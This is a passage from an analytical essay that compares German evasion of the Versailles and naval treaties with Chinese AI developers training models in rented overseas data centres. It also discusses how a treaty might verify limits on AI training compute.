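One of the two party specialists was a Social Democrat, so at some point a member of Scheidemann's own party also knew about the secret budget.

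The Fokkers had British engines, and Speidel recalled that the army sent British-made engines from Russia to the manufacturer in England for repair and then collected them. The manufacturer might have noticed something too, and could have asked how the engines had got to Russia.

Poland had some of the best information. Renate von Natzmer, who worked in the Berlin office that ran Kama, was an informant for the Polish spy Jerzy Sosnowski. By 1931 Polish intelligence knew the school's structure and staff in detail. Yet even with this source, it placed the school near Izhevsk, almost 400 km from its actual site, and thought Katorg, a second code name for Kama, was another tank school. It also missed one of Kama's main purposes, which was to train instructors.

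The army's liaison office in Moscow was not well hidden either. General Ernst Köstring recalled that the Polish military attaché once offered him a lift in the rain and gave the correct address of a secret German army office, probably this one.

Some of the story was in print while the schools were open. Melville (1932), already in its second printing, included a chapter on German military industries in Soviet Russia. More evidence might not have changed much. Statesmen sometimes ignored good sources whose information did not suit their policies, according to a New York Journal of Books review of *Spying on the Reich*, R. T. Howard's history of Western intelligence between the wars.

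### The closures and the value of the sites

Speidel remembered Hitler ordering an end to the cooperation in the summer of 1933. The documents suggest that Lipetsk would have closed anyway. The army decided in the summer of 1932 to shut it, mainly to save money, and told the Soviet side on 11 January 1933, before Hitler became chancellor. By then the army could do more at home. It had already moved observer training to Germany, and in December 1932 Britain, France, Italy and the United States had accepted, with some reservations, Germany's claim to equal rights in armaments.

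Germany and the Soviet Union agreed in May 1933 to restart the gas trials at Tomka, but the Soviet government changed its mind and demanded that the Germans leave by 1 August. Kama closed in the middle of its third course. The Germans had left all three sites by the autumn. At Lipetsk they took the new test aircraft home and left the buildings and about 50 worn-out Fokkers to the Red Air Force.

Johnson's argument that Hitler could not have launched his wars without the technical results of this cooperation seems too strong. Germany had six years after 1933 to train men and develop weapons at home, with far more money than the sites in Russia had received. Most of the joint factories had failed, and the gas tests did not produce a weapon the army wanted to rely on.

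There is a stronger case that the Soviet sites gave Germany a head start of some years, especially in the air. Speidel counted about 450 trained aircrew when Germany began to build its air force openly, and Lipetsk had trained up to half of them. Germany could not have trained fighter pilots at home in the 1920s without being caught, and Lipetsk was the only place it could test its new planes with their weapons.

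Many of the men also reached high rank. Brewminate reports that 22 later Luftwaffe generals had studied, taught or held a command at Lipetsk, and that 17 former Kama students commanded at least a division in the Second World War. If all 17 were German, they were more than half of the 31 officers Germany sent there. Some would probably have been promoted anyway, since the army was growing fast and had few other officers who knew anything about tanks.

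## Training AI models in data centres abroad

Germany sent pilots to Lipetsk and tank officers to Kama because it could not keep the aircraft and tanks at home. A Chinese AI developer that cannot buy advanced American chips has an easier option, because it can use them in another country over the internet. US export rules mostly allowed this until November 2026.

### Renting, leasing and subsidiaries

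To train a model remotely, a developer sends its data and code to the data centre, runs the training from its own office and downloads the trained model. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. It fits on one hard drive and can be downloaded over a one-gigabit internet connection in about four and a half hours.

A developer can rent part of a cloud company's capacity or lease a whole data centre, often paying in advance. In either case, one of its foreign subsidiaries may well sign the contract.

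US rules treated buying advanced chips very differently from renting them. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, confirms that sellers need a licence to supply these chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China. The bureau had required this since before 2025. But in 2009 and again in 2014, it advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could therefore rent machines that it could not buy without a licence.

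### Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed

The best-documented case involves Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It ordered computing power from Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that US investigators suspect of smuggling chips. Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for restricted Nvidia hardware. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which gives the total in Singapore dollars in its headline, describes two large entries for Apex:

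- a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems
- an order worth $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200

Both entries amended an existing agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad. Others covered projects in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

The deposit and the order both come to about $3.45 million per system, so the deposit may have covered the full price of the machines. If so, Apex took on much of an owner's financial risk while legally remaining a customer.

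The price also suggests that these were Nvidia's 72-chip racks, which Megaspeed advertised on its website, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). If so, the 440 systems ordered would have included about 32,000 chips. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, together they could reach the MIRI draft's limit for new training, 10^24 FLOP, in about nine hours at half speed.

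The contracts do not prove that Alibaba trained anything on these machines. The documents do not identify who used the computing power or show whether Chinese firms had remote access. Megaspeed may not have received everything it ordered, because Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Chinese companies use data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train AI models, but it does not name a company, model or site. There is little doubt that Chinese companies train models abroad, but it is hard to say how much training took place or which models it produced.

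On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Apex, Megaspeed and five related companies on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them with AI chips. US officials cited a significant risk that the companies would divert hardware to unauthorised users (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026). The listing is not a legal finding of guilt, and the Megaspeed records do not show hardware reaching China. Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and denied any diversion (Liang, *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*, 2026).

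Rental can also provide cover for smuggling. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Megaspeed had been Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

### From the AI Diffusion Rule to November 2026

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have controlled advanced chips worldwide through a system of licences and exceptions. The rule also added a control on the unpublished parameters of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

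Narrower measures followed in January, when a rule in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China under licence. Applicants had to list remote users who were based, or had parent companies, in China or seven other places, and buyers had to check their own customers. These conditions did not cover the many chips already in Southeast Asia. At the end of August the government was still considering broader limits on remote use, according to *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026).

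The Commerce Department issued those limits on 16 November, and they took effect three days later. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, says the limits are meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing chip restrictions. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because an executive order had changed the official term.

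The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), has two main licence requirements:

- **By user:** Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, needs a licence if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
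- **By place:** Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, which the department considers to have an unacceptable risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

The rule does not ban remote use. Officials decide applications under the first requirement case by case, and they exempt systems that recommend products or posts to users. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies on a large scale after receiving its chips also needs a licence. Data centres already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or face possible export restrictions.

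The government presents the new control as a logical extension of existing ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule also makes "contestable" claims about the legality of earlier arrangements. The law firm's doubts seem reasonable, given the department's advice of 2009 and 2014. Some past projects may still have broken other rules, for example if someone bought the chips on a Chinese company's behalf.

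The November rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model parameters. The new licences therefore cover access to the chips, and the rule adds no new control on the model that a customer downloads afterwards.

### How much computing the rule leaves out

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its total is about 16,000 and the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s.

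The US threshold limits how much computing power Chinese companies can use at once, but not for how long. At half speed, 750 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days and about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, roughly eight times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.

The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a developer that used several unrelated data centres might stay below it at each. Splitting one training run between distant sites would be slower and harder, but the developer could run separate experiments at each site. The rule may still serve its purpose of keeping the largest clusters from Chinese developers. It would be a much looser treaty limit than the MIRI draft's 16 H100s.

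### The comparison with the Soviet sites

The data centres have the same basic weakness as the Soviet sites, because their host country has not accepted the limit either. Like the Soviet Union, Singapore is not bound by the rules in question, and it says it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries".

Singapore is still a more helpful host than the Soviet Union was, since its officials joined the American visit to Megaspeed. The United States can also put pressure on host countries by restricting their supply of chips. In the November rule, it threatens to do this, or to restrict imports, if a country tolerates evasion. The Allies could not put similar pressure on Moscow. The American threat would be weaker if host countries could buy comparable chips from China.

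The legal difference is larger. Germany was breaking a treaty, whereas China has not accepted a limit on AI training and US rules had long allowed cloud access. Calling all overseas training evasion would put ordinary customers in the same category as smugglers. Overseas training would become evasion in the sense used here if China joined a treaty that capped training and its companies then moved prohibited training runs abroad.

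A trained model is also easier to bring home than a trained pilot. The school at Lipetsk had to train each pilot separately and send him home across foreign borders, where officials had some chance of noticing a German officer with a false occupation. The owner of a finished model can download it from abroad in an afternoon without border officials seeing it, then copy it almost for free. An inspector would do better to look for the training while it is going on, when it still needs thousands of chips in one place.

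Those chips are harder to hide than the flying school at Lipetsk was. A 72-chip rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 440 racks would need about 53 megawatts, not counting cooling. Power companies, builders and satellite operators could all notice a site of that size.

Finding the building, however, does not reveal who is using it. Polish intelligence knew who worked at Kama but not where it was, and an investigator looking at a rented data centre is likely to have the opposite problem. The operator may publish the address on its website, while the customer works from an office in another country and leaves no visible trace at the site.

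### Checking customers and counting by control

Cloud companies are well placed to find out who their customers are, because they sign the contracts and receive the money. A proper check would identify the customer's ultimate parent company, the source of its payments and anyone it resells the computing power to.

Apex's link to Alibaba would have been easy for a provider to find. Apex is registered in a building that Alibaba leases, and it made about $4.2 billion in advance payments to Megaspeed and other companies, according to AsiaOne. But before November 2026, the rules usually allowed a provider to go ahead with the contract even if it had identified Alibaba as the parent, so the weakness was more in the rules than in the checks.

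Hidden ownership is a harder problem, because a developer could rent computing power through front companies like those that Shuwei Shao allegedly used to buy servers for Megaspeed. Providers also have a financial reason to avoid scrutinising a customer who pays billions in advance. A treaty could deal with this by having an outside auditor choose which contracts to examine and by penalising providers that check their customers carelessly.

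A treaty could also count computing power by who controls it. If a Chinese company directed a training run in Malaysia, the run would count towards China's limit. The November rule already uses a similar test based on a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent.

| Arrangement abroad | Customer checks by the provider | Counting by who controls the computing |
|---|---|---|
| A subsidiary rents in its own name | Should identify the parent | Removes the advantage of moving abroad |
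| A front company rents for a hidden developer | Work only if the provider traces the money and the real user | Counts the run against the wrong party until someone finds the developer |
| A developer rents from many providers | Show each provider only its own part | Works if providers report to a shared register |
| A provider outside the treaty helps to hide the customer | Fail | Leaves the developer's own government to find the run |

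Control would need a careful definition. On paper, Megaspeed belongs to Swiftdata, another Singapore company, and the only listed officers of both are two Singapore citizens. A test based on headquarters would probably treat Megaspeed as Singaporean. Yet *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes financing that links Megaspeed to Alibaba. Some Chinese companies also set up in Singapore partly to reduce their exposure to tensions with the United States. A better test would be based on who pays for the computing power, who chooses what to train and who receives the finished model.

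The treaty could require the host country to report the chips, the provider to report its customers and the developer's government to report the training. Inspectors could then compare the three reports. Someone hiding a run would have to keep all three consistent, which is harder than falsifying one. But a customer list would not show what the chips had computed, so inspectors would also need workload verification.

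The hardest case would be one in which a government organised the secret training itself, as Germany did with its schools in Russia. The government's own reports would be worthless, and a host country outside the treaty would have no duty to correct them. A treaty could reduce this risk by barring members from supplying chips to countries that refused inspection, but the ban would have to take effect before those countries had built up large stocks.

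## German officers, pilots and engineers kept ready for rearmament

The schools in the Soviet Union trained only a few hundred Germans. Most of the people who would later run a larger army and air force stayed in Germany, where they worked in ministries, garrisons, flying schools and aircraft factories. Much of this work was lawful, because the Treaty of Versailles limited how many soldiers Germany had but not how well it chose and trained them.

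### The Truppenamt and Seeckt's army of leaders

After the treaty abolished the General Staff, the army gave much of the Staff's work to a new office, the Truppenamt ("troop office"). Its four main sections dealt with operations, organisation, statistics and training. It also contained Special Group R, which handled the work in the Soviet Union, and a secret air section that grew from three men to fifteen after the occupation of the Ruhr.

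Historians disagree about whether the Truppenamt was illegal. Burns and Urquidi point out that the treaty dissolved the "Great General Staff" without mentioning the operational staff that any army needs. They cite the historian Harold Gordon, who thought the office was legal. The Allies thought it was illegal in 1925, and they had a good case against the officers who planned mobilisation, since the treaty said the General Staff could not return "in any form".

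The disguise was also careless. The official army list omitted the general staff, but in January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British Army, reported that the German defence ministry's telephone directory listed a "Generalstab" with a chief and four sections.

Seeckt, who commanded the army until 1926, wanted an army of leaders in which each man learned to do the job of the rank above. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, he could be selective because so many former officers needed work. The twelve-year term of service gave him plenty of time to train the men he chose.

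Some writers claim that 40,000 of the 100,000 men in Germany's postwar army were non-commissioned officers (NCOs), such as sergeants. The imperial army of 1914 had about 120,000 NCOs among two million men, or 6 per cent. In March 1926 the Conference of Ambassadors limited NCOs to a quarter of enlisted men, or about 24,000. At the 1914 ratio, Germany could obey this limit and still have enough NCOs for an army of 400,000, four times the legal size. The supply of officers limited expansion more, and the army was very short of trained staff officers when Hitler expanded it.

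The army also trained more men than the treaty allowed. The Control Commission reported in 1925 that early discharges had reached 25 per cent of the army's strength, against a limit of 5 per cent a year. Milne's report estimated that 7,000 men received illegal training in 1929. Some had enlisted for twelve years but left after about three, and others came from patriotic associations for short courses.

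Seeckt had other officers study the lessons of the war. According to *Weapons and Warfare*, he picked 180 for this, and 130 of them worked on air power under Lieutenant Colonel Helmuth Wilberg. Williamson Murray's history *The Luftwaffe* (1983) instead gives 180 as the number of officers with air-war experience whom Seeckt kept in the army, so the size of the study group is uncertain. The historian James Corum found that the Germans also analysed other countries' ideas about air warfare, according to a summary of his research by the bookseller Powell's. Allied inspectors could hardly have stopped officers from reading foreign journals.

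German troops practised with dummies of the weapons they could not have. In early 1932 Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British military attaché in Berlin, described an anti-tank gun with a wooden barrel but a real steel shield, sights and most of a carriage. He thought that if the army had secretly stored barrels, it could arm every unit within hours. In fact the army had hardly any real guns, and expected to need another seven years to give each regiment six.

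### The Black Reichswehr

The army also had a hidden reserve. In May 1921 the government banned the Freikorps, volunteer units that had fought communist uprisings, and Seeckt decided he had too few men left to guard the borders. He formed extra units that posed as labour troops and became known as the Black Reichswehr. Estimates of their strength range from 20,000 to 80,000 men.

The force was plainly illegal, because it took the army over its limit of 100,000 and the treaty also banned paramilitary reserves. It was also a risk to the German government. In the autumn of 1923 one of its commanders, Major Buchrucker, tried to use his men to seize power, and the authorities disbanded the force.

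Germany also kept reserves in its eastern border guard and state police. The border guard eventually had about 45,000 men, many of them from the Stahlhelm, a veterans' league. Former army officers led the state police, who lived in barracks and took part in army exercises. By the summer of 1935 the army had turned police units into three infantry divisions.

Foreign governments found it hard to judge the military value of these men. Milne's sources thought the patriotic associations could supply two million partly trained men. In February 1934 Marshal Pétain told the French government that Germany had 840,000 trained men, when the German army had at most about 215,000. His figure apparently included Nazi paramilitaries, most of whom trained only at weekends and had nothing heavier than small arms.

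### Pilots without an air force

Germany could not have an air force but could have airlines, which the government subsidised heavily. By 1927 they flew farther and carried more passengers than British, French and Italian airlines combined, according to *The Luftwaffe*. The largest, Deutsche Luft Hansa, gave its crews experience in long-distance navigation and instrument flying.

Several organisations used civil flying to cover military training:

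- **The German Air Transport School** opened in Berlin in 1925. Officially it trained airline pilots, but it trained military pilots as well. In 1929 it moved its head office to Braunschweig, where 80 military observers trained after the army moved their course from Lipetsk.
- **Sportflug**, a company that the defence ministry supported from 1924, set up ten schools where serving and former officers could keep up their flying. Sport flying, including gliding, also attracted young people who might later become military pilots.
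- **Severa**, a company sponsored by the navy, ran refresher courses for observers. The navy trained six pilots and six observers a year. It taught young men to fly in the year before they enlisted, so that on paper they were civilians.
- **"Advertising squadrons"** were small military flying units that posed as businesses offering advertising flights, as *Airpower in 20th Century* describes.

After 1925 the army set aside nearly 10 million marks for flying, apparently each year. About half went to the flying schools, aircraft maintenance and air-raid precautions. In November 1930 the army had 167 flying officers on active service.

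The Allies had made some of this easier with the Paris Air Agreement of May 1926, which let Germany build fast aircraft for races and record attempts but still banned military training. Whether a flight was legal could therefore depend on its purpose. When seaplanes took part in German naval exercises in September 1928, Marshal Foch argued that Germany had breached the treaty if the planes belonged to the navy and the 1926 agreement if they were civilian. The British again declined to join his protest.

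### Convertible aircraft and rockets

Manufacturers could also design a civil aircraft with a military version in mind. The best example is the Heinkel He 111, developed after Hitler took power. As an airliner it carried ten passengers and had a smoking lounge in the space its designers intended for bombs. The military version went into mass production soon after Germany announced its air force in 1935.

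Converting airliners into bombers did not always work well. The air force used the Junkers Ju 52 as a stopgap bomber, but *The Luftwaffe* calls it inadequate as a bomber and outstanding as a transport. An inspector who had counted every large airliner as a future bomber would have overestimated the threat.

The treaty did not mention rockets. In 1930 the army assigned one of its officers, Walter Dornberger, to develop liquid-fuel rockets as weapons. His work led to the V-2, the missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp from 1944. Rocket research was lawful in itself, but the treaty required unapproved establishments that designed "arms, munitions, or any war material whatever" to close. That wording was broad enough to cover an army rocket laboratory, although its drafters were thinking of guns and shells. Rockets added nothing to German strength in the 1930s, so the omission did not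 speed up the breakout.

### The speed of the breakout

The table compares German strength around 1932, 1935 and 1939, using the nearest dates for which figures exist. Most of the figures come from Burns and Urquidi or *The Luftwaffe*.

| | Around 1932 | Around 1935 | Around 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | About 100,000 men | 240,000 to 290,000 men (late 1934) | About 100 divisions after mobilisation |
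| Air force personnel | 167 flying officers in the army (1930) | About 1,100 officers and 17,000 men | 15,000 officers and 370,000 men |
| Workers in the aircraft industry | 4,000 (January 1933) | 16,870 (1934) | 204,100 (autumn 1938) |
| Aircraft built | 30 a month (1933) | 425 a month (1936) | About 690 a month |

Breakout time depended on what Germany was building. The navy had a new submarine in service fifteen weeks after the open break with the treaty because the design and parts were already prepared. The army took more than eighteen months to reach 300,000 men.

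The air force took longest to build up. In the summer of 1933, planners found that the aircraft industry could barely produce 1,000 aircraft for the first programme, most of them trainers. After a war game in April 1936, the air staff concluded that their force was still weaker than the French one. According to *The Luftwaffe*, the force began to realise its potential in 1938, five years after Hitler took power.

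### Preserved expertise and new money

Historians differ on how much of this growth came from the work of the 1920s. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his history, Corum, like several other scholars, stresses the air force's gradual development from a secret service under the treaty. Burns and Urquidi argue that illegal work added little to German strength before 1933, and give more credit to lawful advantages such as careful recruitment, good command and discipline. These views can be reconciled, because a small group of experts can matter a great deal later without making a country strong at the time.

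The army's 1932 plan suggests what those experts could have done without Hitler's spending. It called for 21 divisions and 150 aircraft by March 1938, at a cost of 484 million marks. A revision that November raised the target to 570,000 men under arms, and the programme needed another billion marks. Under Hitler, the army reached its first target almost three years early, and by 1936 the aircraft industry was building 150 aircraft about every eleven days.

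More money accounted for most of the difference, though the government hid the spending better than the results. It covered much of the spending with promissory notes from a front company, Metallurgische Forschungsgesellschaft (Mefo). By 1938 it had issued more than 12 billion marks' worth, compared with a budget of 350 million marks for the whole rearmament programme of 1928 to 1932. In 1936 the published budget was about 340 million marks, while the secret one exceeded three billion.

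Germany could not have bought experienced leaders so quickly. Erhard Milch, who organised the growth of the aircraft industry, had run Luft Hansa. By October 1933 the army and navy had transferred 228 officers to the new air force, including highly trained staff officers, and the defence minister insisted on sending the best. But this was a small group to lead a service that had 15,000 officers by 1939. *The Luftwaffe* says that the air force's officer corps never matched the army's and lacked people who understood strategy.

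The expertise Germany had preserved mattered most in the first two or three years of rearmament, when it needed people who knew what to build and how to train others. The size of the forces in 1939 owed much more to spending after 1933. Even a perfectly enforced treaty in the 1920s would not have prevented that spending, although it would have left Hitler with fewer people who knew how to use the money.

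### From secrecy to exaggeration

Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, divided the German effort into three phases. Germany evaded arms control from 1919 to 1926, rearmed in secret from 1927 to 1935, and then combined rearmament with bluff until 1939.

In the first two phases, officials wanted Germany to look weak. The defence ministry made its officer lists secret for the first time in 1932, because they would have shown that the army and navy had too many officers and that many were trained pilots. In 1933 the government invented a story that foreign bombers had dropped leaflets on Berlin, and Hitler used it to argue that Germany was defenceless.

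Hitler still had reason to be cautious. The Saar, a valuable coal region under League administration, was due to vote on its future in January 1935, and the Germans feared that an obvious breach of the treaty might lead France to occupy the region. Germany recovered the Saar on 1 March, and eight days later Hitler announced that he had an air force.

From then on, officials wanted Germany to look strong. They repainted Ju 52 transports to resemble new bombers and flew them in mass displays beside fighters that had no suitable weapons yet. At air shows they demonstrated a hand-built Dornier Do 17 bomber that was much faster than the mass-produced version. They also gave the American aviator Charles Lindbergh factory tours, and he told Allied officials that Germany was too strong to fight.

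The bluff worked on foreign governments. British analysts accepted low estimates of German air strength for years, then within months accepted inflated ones. *The German Air Force* (1939), an estimate in an aviation journal, says that claims of German superiority influenced opinion during the Munich crisis of 1938, when Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. But in the spring of 1939 General Felmy, who was planning an air war against Britain, told his subordinates that the air force had none of the things it needed for a successful bombing offensive.

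Exaggeration also weakened the air force. Hermann Göring, its commander, wanted large numbers of aircraft "to impress Hitler and to enable Hitler, in turn, to impress the world". His staff recommended putting 20 to 30 per cent of production into spare parts, but he refused. After the crisis of 1938, the supply chief reported that spare engines amounted to only 4 or 5 per cent of those in service.

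Before 1935, inspectors might have found pilots Germany was hiding. Afterwards, they could have shown that some of the bombers on display were transports, but by then the Allies had to rely on attachés and invited visitors, who saw mainly what their hosts chose to show them.

### Why knowledge was hard to forbid

Inspectors can count guns, melt them down and check later that nobody has replaced them, but they can't do the same with what an officer learned in the First World War. The treaty's rules on the General Staff, universities and clubs restricted military knowledge only indirectly. To enforce them, inspectors had to judge what people were doing in an office or at a flying club, where the same activity was often legal for one purpose and illegal for another. An AI agreement would face a similar difficulty with researchers' expertise and published models.

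Organisations leave records, though. The Allies could compare the telephone directory with the army list, or the number of discharges with the number the treaty allowed. They could also have asked why so many airline pupils were serving officers. Such checks could reveal a banned staff or an illegal training scheme, but they could not remove the knowledge of the people involved. They would also have shown no violation in an army that had 24,000 excellent sergeants.

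The treaty did more to hold back skills that needed forbidden equipment. Officers could study tank warfare on paper, but they had to go to Kama to learn how a tank behaved. Aircraft engines take years of expensive development, and in the mid-1930s German ones were in some respects behind British and American designs. In 1936 the air ministry cancelled two four-engined bombers because German industry had no engine powerful enough for them. *The Luftwaffe* attributes this to the late start of air rearmament in 1933. The treaty was partly responsible for that delay, although the aircraft firms were also nearly bankrupt and the government had little money to give them.

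## Warships heavier than declared under the naval treaties

A warship's weight can be estimated from its dimensions, but the naval treaties gave no party the right to measure another's ships. Japan, Italy and Germany built ships well above their declared weight, although the main naval powers largely kept to the limits on how many battleships they could have.

### What governments told each other

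Under the Washington treaty, a government that built a new capital ship or aircraft carrier had to tell the other parties the ship's standard displacement, length, beam and mean draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). It had to report these figures before construction and again on completion. The treaty text on ibiblio has no such requirement for cruisers that a navy built for itself.

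The 1936 treaty covered cruisers, destroyers and submarines too, and required fifteen details about each ship. According to the treaty text on NavWeaps, governments also had to report each January any important changes to ships under construction. If a ship grew heavier while being built, its government should therefore have reported the corrected weight.

Germany sent Britain similar reports under the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935. According to Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025), the German naval attaché in London told the Admiralty on 13 November 1935 about two armoured ships of 26,000 tons, each 226 metres long and 30 metres wide. He said Germany had laid them down in February 1934, when the Treaty of Versailles still limited such ships to 10,000 tons.

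The Admiralty could compare these numbers with one another and with what its attachés saw, but it could not send anyone aboard. The political scientist Robert Farley writes in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race* that Japan relied on secrecy and this lack of verification to keep up its deception.

Even an inspector allowed to measure a warship would have had some difficulty checking its declared displacement. Standard displacement excluded fuel, partly so that navies with oceans to cross would not be at a disadvantage. The blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out that no ship was ever in that condition, so the figure had to be calculated, and only the ship's owner had all the weights needed to do so.

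### Declared and true displacement

The best evidence on the German battleships is a navy memo of 18 February 1938, which lists actual and notified figures side by side. Prosecutors at Nuremberg used it against Admiral Erich Raeder, the navy's commander, and it appears in Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*. Raeder corrected an affidavit by one of his own witnesses, saying that the three Deutschland-type ships totalled about 34,000 tons, not 30,000, according to Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*.

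The Italian figures come from Wikipedia's *Zara-class cruiser*. The Japanese figures are less certain. Hoffman, a US Marine Corps officer who taught history at the Naval Academy, writes that Japan understated the displacement of its new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons. An American recognition sheet, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), gives a much higher estimate.

| Ship or class | Declared (tons) | True (tons) | Overshoot | Limit that applied |
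|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mogami, Japan | 8,500 | Up to 11,500 (Hoffman); 14,000 (US wartime estimate) | Up to 35%; 65% | 10,000 per cruiser, and a total for Japan's cruisers from 1930 |
| Zara, Italy | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13 to 17% | 10,000 per cruiser |
| Deutschland, Germany | 10,000 | About 11,300 on average | 13% | 10,000 under Versailles |
| Scharnhorst, Germany | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% | 10,000 until June 1935, then 35,000 |
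| Bismarck, Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% | 35,000 until June 1938, then 45,000 |

Sources also differ on the Bismarck. The Battleship Bismarck Website's *Bismarck Technical Characteristics* gives a standard displacement equal to about 43,300 treaty tons, which would put the ship 24 per cent over the limit.

Once the 1930 treaty limited the total tonnage of Japan's cruisers, Japan could use false figures to have more cruisers as well as bigger ones. If each of the four Mogami-class cruisers was 3,000 tons heavier than declared, Japan hid 12,000 tons, enough for another cruiser. Hoffman argues that false figures gave Japan bigger cruisers but not more of them, which was true only before the 1930 limit.

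### Estimating a ship's weight from outside

A floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside. To estimate that weight, an analyst multiplies length, beam and draught to get the volume of a box around the underwater hull. Because a hull tapers, it fills only part of the box, roughly 50 to 60 per cent for a fast battleship of the period. Each cubic metre of seawater weighs about 1.025 tonnes, and a treaty ton is 1.016 tonnes.

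Germany declared a draught of 7.90 metres for the Bismarck, and the memo gives its length as 241 metres and its beam as 36. A box with these dimensions has a volume of about 68,500 cubic metres. If the hull filled 55 per cent of the box, the ship would weigh about 38,000 treaty tons, 3,000 over the limit.

But the analyst would not know the exact percentage. A range of 50 to 60 per cent gives 34,600 to 41,500 tons, so Germany's declared 35,000 was suspiciously low but possible. The true draught was 8.69 metres, which gives 38,000 to 45,600 tons, entirely above the limit. Understating the draught by 79 centimetres allowed Germany to claim that the ship was legal.

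Draught was also the easiest dimension to lie about, because anyone with a good photograph could estimate a ship's length and beam. The German memo lists one figure each for length and beam but two for draught, the actual figure and the notified one.

Most of what determines a ship's draught is out of sight, and the draught changes whenever the ship takes on fuel. NavWeaps lists the Bismarck's draught as 8.70 metres in standard condition and 9.99 metres fully loaded. Based on the ship's area at the waterline, each 10 centimetres of draught corresponds to about 590 tonnes. An observer who read the depth marks on the hull would still have needed to know what was in the tanks.

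American intelligence apparently rejected Japan's displacement figure for the Mogami but kept its draught figure. Its 1942 sheet listed the cruiser at 14,000 tons with a draught of only 14 feet 9 inches. At that weight, the hull would have had to fill 88 per cent of the box formed by its length, beam and draught, which is closer to the shape of a barge than a fast cruiser. At the official 8,500 tons, it would have filled 54 per cent.

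### How the excess weight came to light

In August 1936, while the Italian Zara-class cruiser Gorizia was off Spain during the civil war, an aviation fuel explosion blew out part of its bow. The ship put into Gibraltar for repairs, where British dockyard workers and naval staff could see that it was much heavier and better armoured than Italy had said. They quietly reported this to their superiors, according to the blog Last Stand on Zombie Island, but Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, did not raise it with the Italian government.

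A repair yard is a good place to check a ship's declared weight, because the staff can measure the hull and see how thick the armour is. But the British had no right to demand such a visit, and they learned about the Italian cruiser Gorizia's weight only because its fuel exploded and it needed repairs.

Britain was less successful with the Bismarck. It received false specifications for the ship in July 1936. The Director of Naval Construction, the Admiralty's chief ship designer, noticed the combination of broad beam and shallow draught, but concluded that Germany meant to use the ship in the Baltic against the Soviet Union. This account comes from Weapons and Warfare, which does not name its sources.

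His conclusion was reasonable because Germany had an ordinary reason to want shallow ships. Raeder testified that German river mouths were too shallow for deep ones at some tides. By early 1937 some officers in naval intelligence suspected that the figures were false. After the launch in February 1939, a British diplomat in Hamburg thought the ship was "drawing a good deal more than she should". Even so, the British believed until after the war that the new German battleships were about the same size as their own.

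Raeder agreed at his trial that any expert would see at a glance that a ship had grown from 10,000 tons to 26,000. A further increase of 20 per cent is much harder to see. The firm figures for the Scharnhorst and Deutschland types come from German files and testimony after the war.

### Raeder's explanation

Raeder did not deny breaking the agreement with Britain. He said the designers had added internal bulkheads to make the ships harder to sink, and that they had little recent experience of building battleships. The ships gradually grew heavier, but the navy reported only the original design figures. When the British prosecutor asked why Germany had not sent a correction, Raeder replied, "I cannot tell you that today."

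The 1938 memo makes this explanation hard to accept. It also covers a larger class of battleship, which Germany planned but never completed. The actual displacement was to be 56,200 tons with a draught of 9.60 metres. Beside this the navy listed three sets of figures it might notify:

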